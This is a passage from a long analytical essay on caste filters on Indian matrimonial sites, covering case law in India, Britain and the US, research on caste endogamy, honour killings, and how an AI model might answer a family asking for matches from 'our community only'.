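The Indian government's instructions to matrimonial sites deal mainly with fraud. The information technology ministry issued an advisory on 6 June 2016. The government told Parliament that it had consulted other ministries, the National Commission for Women, the sites and industry associations. Sites must have users confirm in an agreement that they intend to marry, according to DNA's *Intent to marry agreement must to seek matches online* (2016). NDTV's *Matrimonial sites must verify users with valid IDs* adds that sites must check proof of identity and address, look out for obscene material and not run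 a dating service under another name.

None of these measures concerns caste. Newslaundry's *Rejoice, IT ministry has guidelines for matrimonial websites* (2016) mocked the government for apparently believing that an Aadhaar card, the national identity document, makes a good Indian marriage.

An official source told NDTV that matrimonial sites are "intermediaries" under the Information Technology Act of 2000. The act shields intermediaries from liability for material their users post, but can require that they not select who receives it. A site that only applies a customer's filter has a better claim to this protection than one whose own program decides which castes see a profile. The difference would matter only if a court first found the sorting by caste unlawful.

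### Caste under Britain's Equality Act

British law distinguishes more explicitly between a person choosing a partner and the business serving her. The UK Government's consultation paper *Caste in Great Britain and Equality Law* (2017) says that the Equality Act 2010 does not cover "personal social relations, such as marriage", and that ministers had no intention of extending it to them. The act does cover employers and service providers.

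Mr Begraj, a Dalit, was the practice manager of a law firm, Heer Manak Solicitors. His wife, who also worked there, came from a higher caste, as did their employers. The couple brought a case against the firm, claiming that it had been unhappy about their marriage. The act did not govern their decision to marry, but it could apply to how an employer treated them afterwards. The tribunal heard evidence for nearly 30 days but made no finding on their claims, because the judge withdrew from the case.

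A matrimonial site provides a service, so the Equality Act 2010 would forbid it to discriminate by caste if caste were a protected characteristic. The act doesn't list caste, but it does protect race, which includes colour, nationality and "ethnic or national origins". The act allowed ministers to add caste as an aspect of race, and in 2013 Parliament required them to do so, but they didn't.

In the leading case, a domestic worker, Ms Tirkey, claimed that her employers, the Chandhoks, had mistreated her. She amended her claim to add that they did so partly because of her low status, which was "infected with considerations of caste" (Law & Religion UK, 2014). The Chandhoks asked the tribunal to strike out the amendment, arguing that race did not include caste and that Parliament would not have created a power to add caste if the act already covered it.

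The Employment Appeal Tribunal rejected their argument in December 2014. *Caste Discrimination under UK law* (Ford, 2015) sets out the tribunal's reasons. Judges had already held that "ethnic origins" could include descent, and in a case about a Jewish school they had treated a test of descent through the mother as one of ethnic origin. The tribunal thought Parliament had meant the power over caste to widen existing protection, not to narrow it. Its reading also fitted the United Nations convention on racial discrimination, which covers discrimination based on descent.

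Since people inherit their caste, this reasoning probably covers most caste discrimination. But the judge said he wasn't giving a definitive ruling on whether the act covers caste. The employment tribunal that decided the rest of the case in 2015 relied on ethnic origins. According to *Tirkey v Chandok and another*, a summary by the European Union's rights agency (FRA), the tribunal concluded that the Chandhoks had hired Ms Tirkey because her upbringing had led her to expect a servile position, and not for her skills.

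The UK Government then decided, in *Caste in Great Britain and equality law* (2018), to rely on case law instead of adding caste to the act, and said it would repeal the duty to legislate. It cited the small number of cases, the lack of an agreed definition of caste and the bitterness of the dispute. Of the 16,138 people and groups who responded to its consultation, 8,513 preferred to rely on case law, 2,885 wanted legislation and 3,588 rejected both. More than 60% of the responses came from organised campaigns, so these numbers are a poor measure of public opinion.

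The legal scholar Annapurna Waughray had warned against this course before the decision. In *Caste in Britain*, she argues that the Tirkey judgment left the status of caste open, and that the law will stay uncertain until the Supreme Court rules or more cases accumulate. The government partly conceded the point when it promised to consider intervening if a higher court took up the question. A Dalit customer who sued a matrimonial site in Britain would therefore have to show first that his caste counts as an ethnic origin, and then that the site had discriminated.

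### The Shaadi.com dispute

A Sunday Times test of Shaadi.com in early 2020 raised the possibility of a discrimination claim. In the test, a Brahmin profile received no Scheduled Caste suggestions under its original preferences. Global Dating Insights' *Shaadi.com Accused of Caste Discrimination in Algorithms* adds that the site required users to state their caste or "sub-community".

The barrister Chris Milsom, who led Britain's first successful caste claim in 2015, thought the site might be breaking the Equality Act. He told the newspaper that by making users state their caste, sites "are either discriminating themselves, or knowingly aiding discrimination by users".

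The argument that the site unlawfully helps its users discriminate is weak. The act forbids helping others break it, but a user who rejects a Dalit suitor doesn't break it. Milsom's suggestion that the site itself might be discriminating is stronger. A Dalit subscriber joins for introductions, just as a Brahmin does. If the site's own settings hide him from people who never chose to exclude him, he gets a worse service because of his caste.

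Shaadi.com denied any built-in bias. It also said in The Tribune's *Indian matrimonial site under fire in UK over ‘caste-based discrimination’* that it gave everyone equal opportunity and did not "remove any community from user preferences". It defended the question about community as "an important proxy to determine lifestyle fitment", a shorter version of the argument from continuity of family life.

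The newspaper's test and the company's denial could both be accurate if a default setting, not the matching program, caused the exclusion. The Covai Post (2020) notes that Shaadi.com also has dedicated pages for dozens of communities, so a user's initial settings could depend on which page she joined through. The press reports don't make clear who selected the preferences in the test, and no tribunal seems to have examined them.

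### The Roommates.com reasoning

American courts have examined a similar service, the roommate-matching site Roommate.com, in much more detail. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them. It also asked what they wanted in a roommate, and used the answers to match them and limit their searches. Two fair housing organisations sued under the federal Fair Housing Act and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, the state law at issue in the Cisco case.

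The company's first defence was section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, accepted this defence only for a free-text box. It rejected the defence for the required questions, the restricted searches and the matching, all of which the company had designed. The trial court then found that these features broke both housing laws, and ordered the company to stop and to pay $494,714.40 in legal fees.

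The Ninth Circuit overturned that result in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com* (2012). The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in the sale or rental of a "dwelling", which Chief Judge Alex Kozinski thought could mean either a whole home or, less naturally, a share of one. He chose the first reading because the second might conflict with the Constitution, which protects people's freedom to enter or refuse intimate relationships without undue state interference. Courts prefer a reasonable reading of a statute that avoids such a conflict, so he concluded that the law should "stop … at the front door" and not cover the choice of a roommate.

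Kozinski gave examples of choices that a wider law would take away. A woman may want to live only with women, for modesty or safety. An Orthodox Jew may want a roommate who keeps the same dietary rules and won't heat non-kosher food in a kosher microwave. He also mentioned a woman who had advertised on a church bulletin board for a "female christian roommate". The federal housing department had dismissed a complaint against her, partly out of deference to the Constitution.

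The court held that because users could lawfully choose a roommate by sex or sexual orientation, the company could lawfully help them do so through its website. The court let the company rely on its users' right to intimate relationships, although the company had no such right of its own.

This reasoning extends easily to a person choosing a spouse. The court listed marriage among the relationships that the right already protects, and it could think of few people closer than roommates, apart from immediate family or a romantic partner. The reasoning also supports allowing a matrimonial site to apply a filter its customer has chosen. But nobody has tested it on caste. The plaintiffs objected to sorting by sex, sexual orientation and family status, and the court was interpreting housing laws, which do not mention matchmaking.

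Judge Sandra Ikuta disagreed with part of the decision. She accepted that the federal law doesn't cover roommates but thought California's law does, because it makes an exception for advertisements seeking a roommate of one sex and none for race. A state commission had read the California law the same way in 1998, when it ruled against two roommates who had rejected a prospective roommate because she was black. A judge may therefore be willing to protect preferences about sex but hesitate over race, and caste looks more like race than sex in this respect.

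The Roommate.com decision would be less useful to a company that sorts by caste on its own initiative. Roommate.com won by relying on choices its users had made, and a user who has expressed no preference about caste has made no choice that a court would need to protect.

### California's civil rights act and dating sites

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act requires businesses of every kind to provide full and equal services to everyone, regardless of race, religion, ancestry, national origin and several other traits. The Ninth Circuit based its test for intimate relationships partly on a 1987 Supreme Court decision about the same act, which held that a Rotary club was too large and open for the relationships among its members to be considered intimate. A matrimonial site with millions of customers is larger and more open than a Rotary club, but the marriages that result are among the most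 intimate relationships people have.

Customers have used the act against dating companies with some success. Gay and lesbian Californians sued eHarmony because it would not match them, and the company settled in 2010. The owner of ChristianMingle settled a similar case in 2016 and agreed to let users search for partners of their own sex. Neither settlement binds a court, but in *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018) a California appeal court allowed a man to pursue his claim that Tinder had broken the act by charging users over 30 more than younger ones.

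All these claims concerned what the company offered or charged. None of the customers argued that another user had to date them. A Dalit man would be making the same kind of complaint if he sued a site for refusing him an account or charging him more, but not if he sued because one woman had filtered him out.

A default that hides Dalits falls between these two. The nearest precedent is *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), in which a woman claimed that Facebook had withheld insurance advertisements from her because of her sex and age. A California appeal court allowed her case to continue and held that section 230 didn't protect the company's own tools for deciding who saw the advertisements. A Dalit customer could similarly argue that a site's default had withheld his profile from other users.

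A plaintiff suing under the Unruh Act would usually have to prove intentional discrimination, which is easier to show for a box that the company ticked than for a program that learned caste from users' clicks. The plaintiff would also have to persuade the court that "ancestry" or another listed trait includes caste, which is still in dispute in the Cisco case.

### Where an AI assistant stands

The law seems clear about the user's choice and unclear about almost everything that a service adds to it.

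| Act | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A person turns down a match because of his caste | Lawful in all three countries |
| An assistant applies a caste filter that the user has requested | Probably lawful, though no court has ruled on caste |
| A matrimonial site opens its form with some castes already excluded | Untested, with a plausible claim against the site in Britain and California |
| A site's assistant ranks customers by caste when nobody has asked | Untested, with a similar claim |
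| A site refuses Dalit customers or charges them more | Probably unlawful, if the courts accept that the law covers caste |

The laws on services mainly protect customers, and the 40 men in Pune are not customers of the assistant. The woman pasted in their biodatas. If a general assistant marked one of them down for being Dalit, he would have trouble showing that it had denied him a service. If a matrimonial site built its own assistant on the same model, the men would be the site's customers and could make that argument. The same answer could therefore carry more legal risk on a matrimonial site than in a general chat.

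Guessing people's characteristics adds to the legal risk. According to the UK Government's consultation paper, direct discrimination includes treating someone worse because of a characteristic he is wrongly thought to have. If a British site's assistant excluded a man because it wrongly inferred from his surname that he was Dalit, the site could therefore face a claim. Data protection law may also restrict such guesses.

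It is also unclear who would be liable. An operator that instructs its assistant to show Brahmins only Brahmins would be the obvious defendant, because it set the default itself. If the model favours same-caste matches without that instruction, the operator may not know, and a claimant might also try to sue the company that built the model. Section 230 may not protect either company, because the assistant writes its own recommendation instead of passing on what a user wrote. An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by including all communities in every search by default and applying a caste preference only when the user states one.

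## Whether filters strengthen caste endogamy or only reflect it

Much of the dispute over caste filters depends on whether they change whom people marry. If the family in Pune would choose a man from its own jati whatever list it saw, the filter only saves an afternoon of reading. But if the woman would have liked one of the 15 men from other communities and never sees his profile, the filter has helped to bring about a same-caste marriage, and the argument for refusing "our community only" is much stronger.

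Marriage statistics alone can't show whether filters strengthen caste endogamy or only reflect it. Only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste in the 1970s, long before the first Indian matrimonial sites opened in the late 1990s, so filters did not create endogamy. They may still help to maintain it, now that more families look for matches among strangers online. To find out, researchers would need to compare the choices people make when they can see all the candidates with the choices they make when a search tool hides some.

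### What families chose when they could see every letter

The most detailed evidence on preferences dates from before most families searched online. Banerjee and colleagues interviewed 783 families who had advertised for a bride or groom in *Anandabazar Patrika*, a Bengali newspaper, between October 2002 and March 2003. Families seeking a bride had received an average of 83 letters, and those seeking a groom 23. Each family said which letters it planned to pursue. The researchers copied up to five of these letters and up to ten of the others, then recorded each candidate's caste, education, income, looks and other traits.

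The researchers compared the letters each family kept with those it dropped to estimate how much each trait mattered when the others were equal. They left out advertisements that gave a phone number, so the letters would contain nearly everything the family knew about a candidate. Families pursued about 28% of the letters. Sharing the family's caste raised a prospective groom's chance of being pursued by 13 percentage points and a prospective bride's by 17. For families seeking a bride, a shared caste mattered about as much as the difference between almost no schooling and a master's degree, or three shades of skin tone. Families seeking a groom were as likely to pursue a man of their own caste as a man from another caste with a predicted income 50% higher.

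These choices probably reflect whom the families wanted rather than whom they thought they could get. The letter writers had already shown interest, so families had little reason to pass over a good candidate for fear of refusal. The families also ranked the letters by how much they liked them, whether or not they planned to reply, and the results were almost identical.

Caste was also not simply a proxy for schooling or culture. About 40% of people in the lowest-ranked group had more education than the median Brahmin. Controlling for cultural details in the letters, such as the ability to sing, did not weaken the preference. The researchers couldn't rule out that caste stood for customs that nobody mentions in a letter, which are the ones that defenders of family continuity care about most.

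Families varied widely around this average. About a third showed no preference for their own caste, including around 40% of those seeking a groom. Their advertisements were also only a rough guide to their behaviour. Between a quarter and a third of families included the phrase "caste no bar", but imprecise estimates imply that these families still favoured their own caste, by about 8 points for grooms and 11 for brides.

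### Why marrying within caste costs so little

Banerjee and colleagues explain why the strong preference for marrying within caste has lasted even as education and pay came to matter more. Both sides of the market share the preference, and the castes in this market are fairly similar in education and other traits. Most people can therefore turn away candidates from other castes and still find the kind of spouse they would have chosen anyway.

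Suppose two jatis, A and B, each have 100 men and 100 women, and everyone would like a graduate spouse. In the balanced case, half the men and half the women in each jati are graduates. In the unbalanced case, each jati still has 50 graduate women, but A has 80 graduate men and B has 20.

| Case | Couples of the same jati | Graduates who marry a graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, everyone marries within the jati | 100% | 200 of 200 |
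| Balanced, nobody minds about jati | about 50% | 200 of 200 |
| Unbalanced, everyone marries within the jati | 100% | 140 of 200 |
| Unbalanced, nobody minds about jati | about 50% | 200 of 200 |

When the jatis are balanced, the caste rule doubles the share of same-jati couples, and no one has to give up a graduate spouse. When they are unbalanced, 30 graduate men in A and 30 graduate women in B have to choose between a spouse from their own jati and a graduate spouse. The rule would also force a trade-off if people in B strongly wanted to marry into the higher-ranked A, because a graduate from B might then accept a less educated spouse from A in exchange for rank. Banerjee and colleagues found that the main castes in their data were roughly balanced and that few families were trying to marry into a higher caste.

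The researchers tested the idea with a matching procedure that Gale and Shapley published in 1962. Each man proposes to the woman he ranks highest. Each woman holds on to her best offer and turns down the others, and the rejected men try their next choice until every man has a match. When the researchers used the preferences they had estimated from the letters, 93% of the simulated couples shared a caste. When they removed caste from everyone's preferences, the share fell to 20%. The couples otherwise looked much the same. Husbands were still about six years older than their wives, and the share of couples with equal education rose only from 56% to 60%.

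The fall from 93% to 20% comes from a simulation that removes the caste preference itself. A matrimonial site that drops its caste filter changes only which profiles people see, so the fall is not an estimate of what removing filters would do.

Families give up little in other qualities by marrying within their caste, which gives some support to both sides. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that economic growth alone won't undermine caste in marriage, which suggests that endogamy would survive without filters. But a family that doesn't care about caste loses nothing by choosing a man from another jati who is just as good a match in other respects, so the order in which candidates appear could decide whom it chooses. For the third of families with no caste preference, a filter that someone else switched on might determine whom they meet. The researchers did not test this; it is an inference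 from their model.

The newspaper itself may have worked as a filter, because it usually printed advertisements under caste headings. Two-thirds of the letters that mentioned a caste came from the advertiser's own caste, as did about 75% of the letters that families pursued. Of the brides and grooms who had married a year later, roughly 70% had married within their caste. Since the caste-blind simulation produced only 20% same-caste marriages, most of the sorting had apparently happened before families read the letters. Some of it came from the letter writers' own preferences, and some may have come from the headings, which let readers go straight to one caste's advertisements. The study can't show how much the headings contributed.

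The families were also unusual in that about 85% of the brides and grooms had a degree and only 3–4% came from Scheduled Castes. Far more of the couples married across caste lines than in national surveys, partly because the researchers counted different Brahmin groups as separate castes. The finding that families prefer their own caste, but have no preference between higher and lower castes, is therefore weak evidence about how they treat Dalit candidates.

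### Who is open to other castes on matrimonial sites

Rajadesingan, Mahalingam and Jurgens (2019) collected 313,308 Shaadi.com profiles of Hindus in India and the United States for *Smart, Responsible, and Upper Caste Only*. They counted a user as open to inter-caste marriage if the profile had the site's "Caste No Bar" option selected. In India, about 24% of people who posted their own profiles were open to it, compared with 21% of closely matched people whose relatives posted for them.

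Indian users with higher incomes were more open to inter-caste marriage, as were better-educated users who posted their own profiles. With other traits held equal, members of non-Brahmin upper castes were more open than members of Scheduled Castes, who were more open than OBCs. Brahmins were the least open. Users in southern states were less open than those in the north, although in Pew's survey southerners objected to inter-caste marriage much less than people in central India did.

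Among Indians in the United States, 14% were open to marrying outside their caste, compared with 23% of matched users in India. Within the United States, openness rose with the number of profiles within 50 miles. This is some evidence against the worry that a bigger pool of candidates only makes it easier to stay within caste, though the researchers caution that more open people may have moved to the big cities.

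Shaadi.com's form recorded new users as not open to inter-caste marriage unless they changed the setting. Rajadesingan and colleagues treat this default as a sign of the social bias against such marriages. The default also weakens their measure, because a user who skipped the question looks the same as one who cares deeply about caste.

*Digitized Matchmaking* (Ferry and Subtil, 2023), a working paper from French research centres in New Delhi and Pondicherry, used a measure with the opposite weakness. It examined which jatis users listed as acceptable in 124,435 profiles of unmarried Hindus in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh, and counted users who left the list empty as indifferent to caste. Among Brahmins, 80% listed some jatis but no Dalit one, 16% left the list empty, and only about 4% listed a Dalit jati. Among Dalits, 27% left the list empty.

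Just 42% of the Brahmin men would accept only Brahmins, so many Brahmin profiles probably accepted some other castes while leaving out every Dalit one. Waghmore called this pattern a "purity line" after reading a few newspaper advertisements, and here it appears in a very large sample. Users don't always leave a jati off their list deliberately, because people on the site described their castes in 4,622 different ways. But if the site searches by that list, Dalit candidates whose jatis are missing won't appear in the results, whether or not the user meant to exclude them.

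The results from Uttar Pradesh and Shaadi.com conflict on social class. Richer users were more open to other castes on Shaadi.com, but in Uttar Pradesh, richer and better-educated users were more likely to want only their own. The samples differ, which may explain the conflict, but the forms also differ. Accepting other castes takes an extra click on Shaadi.com, while naming a caste takes one on the Uttar Pradesh site. If educated and well-off users fill in forms more thoroughly, they would appear more open on Shaadi.com and less open on the other site, and both studies would have partly measured willingness to fill in a form. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

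### What "efficiency" in endogamy means

Ferry and Subtil conclude that matrimonial sites make caste endogamy more efficient, in that a family can state its caste, set a filter and find suitable strangers, perhaps more effectively than through its own social circle.

Filters can save a family time without changing who marries whom, for example if the family finds the same kind of son-in-law in a week instead of a year. Faster searching strengthens endogamy only if a slower search would have led some families to give up and look outside their caste. The study can't show whether this happens, because it covers profiles rather than marriages and has no comparison with families who searched offline.

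In her article for CRFR, Sen makes the stronger claim that matrimonial sites "actively monitor and enforce" endogamy, but ethnography can't establish whom users would have married without the sites.

People prefer their own group even when nothing filters their choices. Banerjee and colleagues cite an American speed-dating study in which the organisers assigned partners at random and participants still strongly preferred their own race. Dating sites may add to such preferences. Ferry and Subtil cite research from France and the United States showing that online dating tends to reproduce and reinforce class and racial divisions.

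The comparison with India is uncertain because the alternatives to a website differ. Without one, an American may meet someone at work or at a party, where nobody has screened people by race, while an Indian family will often ask relatives, who know everyone's caste and choose accordingly. A matrimonial site with a caste filter could therefore be more closed than an American party but still more open than a search through relatives.

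### Experiments with invented grooms

Experiments can show how firmly families hold to a caste preference. In *Can't Buy Me Love?*, Dugar, Bhattacharya and Reiley (2012) placed newspaper advertisements for invented grooms and varied the men's caste and income. They found that higher-caste women discriminated against lower-caste grooms, but less so as the advertised monthly income rose. Because the researchers chose the caste and income themselves, hidden differences between the men can't explain the result.

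This counts against the claim that a filter only saves time. Some families would evidently accept a man from a lower caste if he earned enough, but a hard filter removes him before they learn his income. Families might also accept a lower-caste man because of an unusual job or a shared interest, though the experiment tested only income. A soft preference would still let families consider these men.

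Researchers have also posted invented profiles on matrimonial sites, varying traits such as caste and education and counting the interest each profile receives. These experiments are good evidence of what people prefer, but they don't measure how filters affect those preferences, because the search tool stays the same throughout.

### Jeevansathi's fall from 91% to 54%

If filters only reflect preferences, a large fall in their use should mean that preferences have changed. One test is the fall in the share of Jeevansathi users with strict caste preferences, from 91% to 54%. In the largest cities, the share is now 49%. These figures come from a company press release, *Marriage Timelines Shift, Remarriage Rises* (Lokmat Times, 2026), announcing *The Big Shift*, a report that combines Jeevansathi user records from 2016 to 2025 with a survey of more than 30,000 active users. The company calls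 the fall "a significant mindset shift".

Part of the fall may come from a change in who uses the site. ThePrint suggests that people tired of dating apps have moved to matrimonial sites, and they may never have cared much about caste. The company's figures also show that users' median age has risen from 27 to 29 and the share seeking a second marriage has grown from 11% to 16%. Users manage 77% of profiles themselves, up from 67% in 2016. In the Shaadi.com data, people who posted their own profiles were somewhat more open to other castes.

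Most of these changes are too small to explain the fall of 37 percentage points. The share of self-managed profiles rose by 10 points. Even if every family-managed profile had a strict caste preference and no self-managed profile did, that rise would lower the overall share with a strict preference by only 10 points. By the same reasoning, the growth in remarriage could account for at most 5 points. An influx from dating apps could explain more, but the company gives no figure for it.

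A change in the form could also explain a large fall. If Jeevansathi once selected the strict option by default for new users and later stopped, the share would drop without anyone changing their mind. The press release doesn't describe how the setting worked in either year.

Some users may still have a caste preference but express it in other words. *‘Our vibes didn’t match’*, an August 2026 Gulf News article by Stephen N R, reports relationship coach Sidhharrth S Kumaar's view that caste can reappear as "cultural compatibility" or "similar traditions". A user who writes such a phrase in a profile and leaves the caste setting alone is no longer counted in the company's 54%, but may be looking for the same people as before.

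Jeevansathi could clear up much of this by publishing how often its users contact people of other castes and how often those people reply. If fewer users set strict filters and more contacted people of other castes, that would be good evidence that preferences had changed.

### A trial that would settle it

The evidence so far suggests that filters have the least effect on families who feel strongly about caste, since they would otherwise sort the profiles by hand. Filters probably have more effect on people who have no firm preference, or who would accept a match from another caste in exchange for something else they value. Nobody yet knows how many marriages this affects.

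A matrimonial site could test whether filters strengthen caste endogamy or only reflect it by changing a default. At the time of the 2019 study, Shaadi.com's form marked new users as closed to other castes by default. The site could give a random half of its new users a form that marks them as open instead, and still let everyone change the setting. Because assignment would be random, a consistent difference between the groups would be the effect of the default.

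The trial would have to count marriages as well as clicks, because people may browse widely and still marry within their caste. That would take time and a large sample. If 5% of one group and 6% of the other married across caste, the site would need about 8,000 marriages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A large site could reach that number if enough users reported whom they had married.

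The users in such a trial would also affect one another. A woman with the open setting might look for a man whose closed setting hides him from her, so the trial would understate the effect of changing everyone's default. The site could reduce this problem by assigning whole cities to one setting or the other, since many people search near home.

None of the studies described here varied a default on a live matrimonial site. The closest is the experiment by Ma and Gajos, in which changes to a simulated dating website reduced racial bias in people's choices. But the participants weren't choosing a spouse, and their parents weren't involved.

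A trial of defaults would help an operator design its form, but it would be less useful for deciding how an assistant should answer the parents in Pune, who have already said what they want. For that, an AI company could study users who ask for their own community without saying "only". It could show some of them just the matching profiles, and show others the same profiles followed by the rest. If both groups contacted the same sort of people, the hard filter would mostly be saving time. If the group with the longer list contacted noticeably more people from other castes, the filter would be hiding candidates whom some families were willing to meet.

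## Whose preference the assistant is serving

The liberty argument protects the woman in Pune, not her mother, because she is the one who will live with the husband. But the person typing may be her mother, a brother or a paid matchmaker, and the assistant can't tell which from the phrase "our community only". By Jeevansathi's own count, someone other than the person seeking a spouse still manages nearly a quarter of its profiles. If the rule is her parents' and she disagrees with it, an assistant that applies it helps them override her, even though her freedom was the reason for helping.

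### Who chooses the husband

In *The Decline of Arranged Marriage?*, Allendorf and Pandian (2016) studied marriages between 1970 and 2012 using responses from about 46,000 women in the India Human Development Survey. The survey first asked who had chosen the husband. If a woman said that only her parents or relatives had, it then asked whether she had any say. Allendorf and Pandian counted those who said yes as having chosen jointly. This probably explains how the same survey can show both that relatives chose 73% of husbands and that most marriages involved joint choice.

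By their count, the share of women with no say fell from half in the 1970s to about a third in the 2000s. Joint choice rose from 47% to about two-thirds, while the share of women who chose alone rose only from 3% to 6%. Across Pune and the other cities outside the six largest, parents alone chose in 20% of the most recent marriages. The woman in Pune therefore probably has a say, but an assistant can't assume she does.

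Having a say can also mean very little. Of the women who chose jointly, 58% first met their husband on the wedding day, so many must have agreed to marry a man they knew mostly from what others told them. Sen found that Kolkata families consider the bride and groom too inexperienced to make this decision, so parents oversee it, often with advice from relatives and matchmakers. In an older article, NCAER's *Marriage in India*, the head of Shaadi.com recalls that parents and older siblings used to line up candidates whom the future spouse could veto. But a woman can veto only the men she is shown, so if her parents apply the caste filter first, they have already decided which castes she can choose from.

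Allendorf and Pandian found that 17% of the marriages women chose alone were inter-caste, compared with under 5% of those involving parents. Part of this gap may arise because women who love a man from another caste don't ask their parents. Still, more than four in five of the women who chose alone married within their caste, so a caste filter isn't in itself a sign of pressure. Inter-caste marriage rose only from 4% to 6% while it became the norm for women and their parents to choose together. Either most daughters agree with their parents about caste, or parents will discuss everything except caste, and the survey can't show which.

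### Four situations behind one instruction

The woman in Pune may want a husband from her own community as much as her parents do. She may not care about caste but accept their rule because their happiness matters to her. She may fear what they will do if she refuses. Or she may not know that anyone is searching, because her mother has pasted in the profiles.

Applied to these situations, the three positions would probably recommend the following.

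| Her situation | Help with the filter | Refuse it | Help, but limit what the assistant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She shares the wish | Give her the nine profiles | Decline to sort by caste | Give her the nine and mention the 12 blanks |
| She defers to her parents | Give her the nine | Decline, and offer to compare all 40 men on other criteria | Give her the nine, and discuss her own view if she raises it |
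| She fears the consequences of refusing | Give her the nine, and help with her safety if she wants it | Make an exception, or risk adding to the danger | Give her the nine without suggesting a wider search |
| She doesn't know of the search | Give her mother a provisional list, for the daughter to accept or change | Decline to sort by caste | Give her mother the nine, but write nothing in the daughter's name |

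The argument for refusing leads to nearly the same answer in every case, because on that view the user's motive makes no difference. The exception is a user who is acting out of fear. The argument rests partly on the premise that refusing does little harm, which is false for a woman whose father has demanded a list and will be angry if she comes back without one.

Fear also weakens the case for helping her on grounds of liberty, since a choice made under threat isn't fully free. The better reason for giving her the list is that she knows her family and the assistant doesn't, so it has no grounds to overrule her if she thinks complying is safest for now.

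Deference to parents is hard to assess. Adults often give up something they want for their parents' sake, and a defender of liberty will say that this is a choice like any other. But a daughter who has heard since childhood that marrying out would kill her grandmother may have trouble telling deference from fear, and the self-questioning that Emens recommends would suit her.

If the daughter doesn't know about the search, much depends on what her mother does next. The daughter can still turn down all nine men, so a defender of the filter can treat the list as ordinary family research, as long as she sees it before anything is agreed. But if her mother asks the assistant to write to one of the families posing as the daughter, that would deceive both the man and the daughter, and none of the three positions gives a reason to help with it.

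### Violence against couples

A woman's fear of her family may be well founded. Kavin Selvaganesh, a 27-year-old IT worker from Tamil Nadu, was hacked to death on 27 July 2025. He was seeing a woman from a different community, and prosecutors accuse her brother of the killing. ETV Bharat's *Madras HC Quashes Chargesheet Against Surjith’s Parents In Nellai Kavin Honour Killing* (2026) reports that the High Court dropped the charges against the brother's parents in September 2026 but let those against another relative stand.

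Indians call such crimes "honour killings" because the killers believe the victim has disgraced their family or caste. The National Crime Records Bureau began counting them as a separate motive for murder in 2014. It recorded 25 in 2020, 33 in 2021 and 18 in 2022, according to Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *In the Name of "Honour"*. Rediff's *Honour Killings Hit Six-Year Peak* (2025) reports 38 for 2023, the highest count in six years. India registers about 27,000 murders of all kinds a year.

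The official figures for honour killings are almost certainly too low. India has no national offence of honour killing, so police usually register these cases as ordinary murders, and they are counted as honour killings only if someone records the motive. In a study reported by The Wire, Shewli Kumar of the Tata Institute of Social Sciences and the lawyer Iswarya Subbiah call the figures unreliable and partial for this reason. Yearly changes may therefore reflect how police record cases as much as how many people died.

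Campaigners' counts are higher. The Tamil Nadu Untouchability Eradication Front, a group affiliated to the Communist Party of India (Marxist), counted nine suspected honour killings in the state between May and early July 2026, according to DT Next's *TNUEF seeks special law as nine suspected honour killings rock Tamil Nadu* (2026). At that rate, Tamil Nadu alone would have 54 a year, more than the official 2023 total of 38 for the whole country. But the Front is campaigning for a new law, courts haven't established the motives, and those two months may have been unusually bad. The true national number is probably well above 38, but nobody knows by how much.

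These counts also don't separate interfaith couples from inter-caste ones, and they leave out everything short of murder. The New Indian Express' *CPM’s model bill upholds adults’ right to choose partner* (2026) reports that a model bill drafted by the Front also treats threats, confinement, forced marriage and forced separation as honour crimes. A woman in Pune is much more likely to face one of these than to be killed, and there is no official figure for these crimes.

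Relationships between people from two different Dalit castes can also be dangerous. In June 2024, Azhagendran, a 27-year-old Arundhathiyar man in a relationship with a Pallar woman, was beheaded. According to The News Minute's *Honour killing victims’ families depose before TN panel* (2026), police could not use the Prevention of Atrocities Act, because both castes are Dalit, and had to treat the case as simple murder.

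### New state laws

In April 2026 the southern state of Karnataka enacted a law on freedom of choice in marriage and crimes in the name of honour. Under the law, two adults who agree to marry don't need the consent of their parents, caste or clan. It criminalises pressuring a couple into giving up a marriage, locking them up, taking their phones or performing death rites for a living daughter. Anyone who kills in the name of honour faces at least five years in prison, on top of the ordinary punishment for murder. Police must protect a couple within six hours of a request.

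The act takes effect only when the state government announces a date, which it doesn't seem to have done by October 2026. The News Minute (2026) reported that members of the Bharatiya Janata Party opposed the act in the state assembly, arguing that it was unnecessary.

The preamble to Karnataka's act states, as Ambedkar argued, that endogamy preserves caste, but the act punishes only people who try to impose it on others. Parents in Bengaluru would remain free to look for a groom from their own jati, but would risk prosecution if they used threats to separate their daughter from a man she had chosen. The act doesn't apply in Pune, which is in Maharashtra, but an assistant could make the same distinction anywhere.

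Tamil Nadu may pass a similar law. A commission under the retired judge K. N. Basha has been studying the question since late 2025, and in August 2026 a minister promised legislation once the commission reports, according to News Today's *TN plans special law against honour killings* (2026). A month after the commission asked political parties for their views, the largest, including the governing party, had not replied, according to DT Next's *1 month on, major parties yet to respond to honour-killing panel*. Gujarat's government, by contrast, has proposed that couples registering a marriage submit their parents' identity documents to show that the parents know about it, according to *Inter-caste relationships* (2026) from Vision IAS, an exam-preparation digest of the news.

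### What the danger means for a filter

An assistant that urges the woman in Pune to look beyond her community bears none of the risk if she does. In most families the worst result is an argument, but the assistant can't tell which families would react more severely. This is a reason to leave the filter alone unless she asks about alternatives, even for a company that thinks inter-caste marriage is good for India.

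The same violence is a reason to worry about helping to enforce a filter. Some families use threats to enforce the rule, and a tool that helps them apply it can become part of the coercion. A father might ask the assistant to work out the caste of a man his daughter has been messaging, or to draft a letter telling the man's family to keep away. The assistant should refuse both requests, even if it would list nine grooms for him. Neither request helps anyone choose a spouse, and the first could put the man in danger.

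An assistant also should not present violence as the likely result of marrying out. Hundreds of thousands of households in Telangana alone report an inter-caste marriage, and killings are rare by comparison, even if the official count misses most of them. Attaching a warning about honour killings to every Dalit profile would frighten women into obeying a rule their parents might have relaxed.

### Who is typing, and when to ask

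A matrimonial site often knows whether a relative created the profile, because its form includes that question. A general assistant usually has only the text of the request. "My daughter is 29" suggests a parent, and "my parents want" suggests the woman herself, but the assistant can't verify either. A mother may write as her daughter to avoid having to explain the situation. Families also share phones, and Karnataka's lawmakers considered phone confiscation by relatives common enough to make it an offence.

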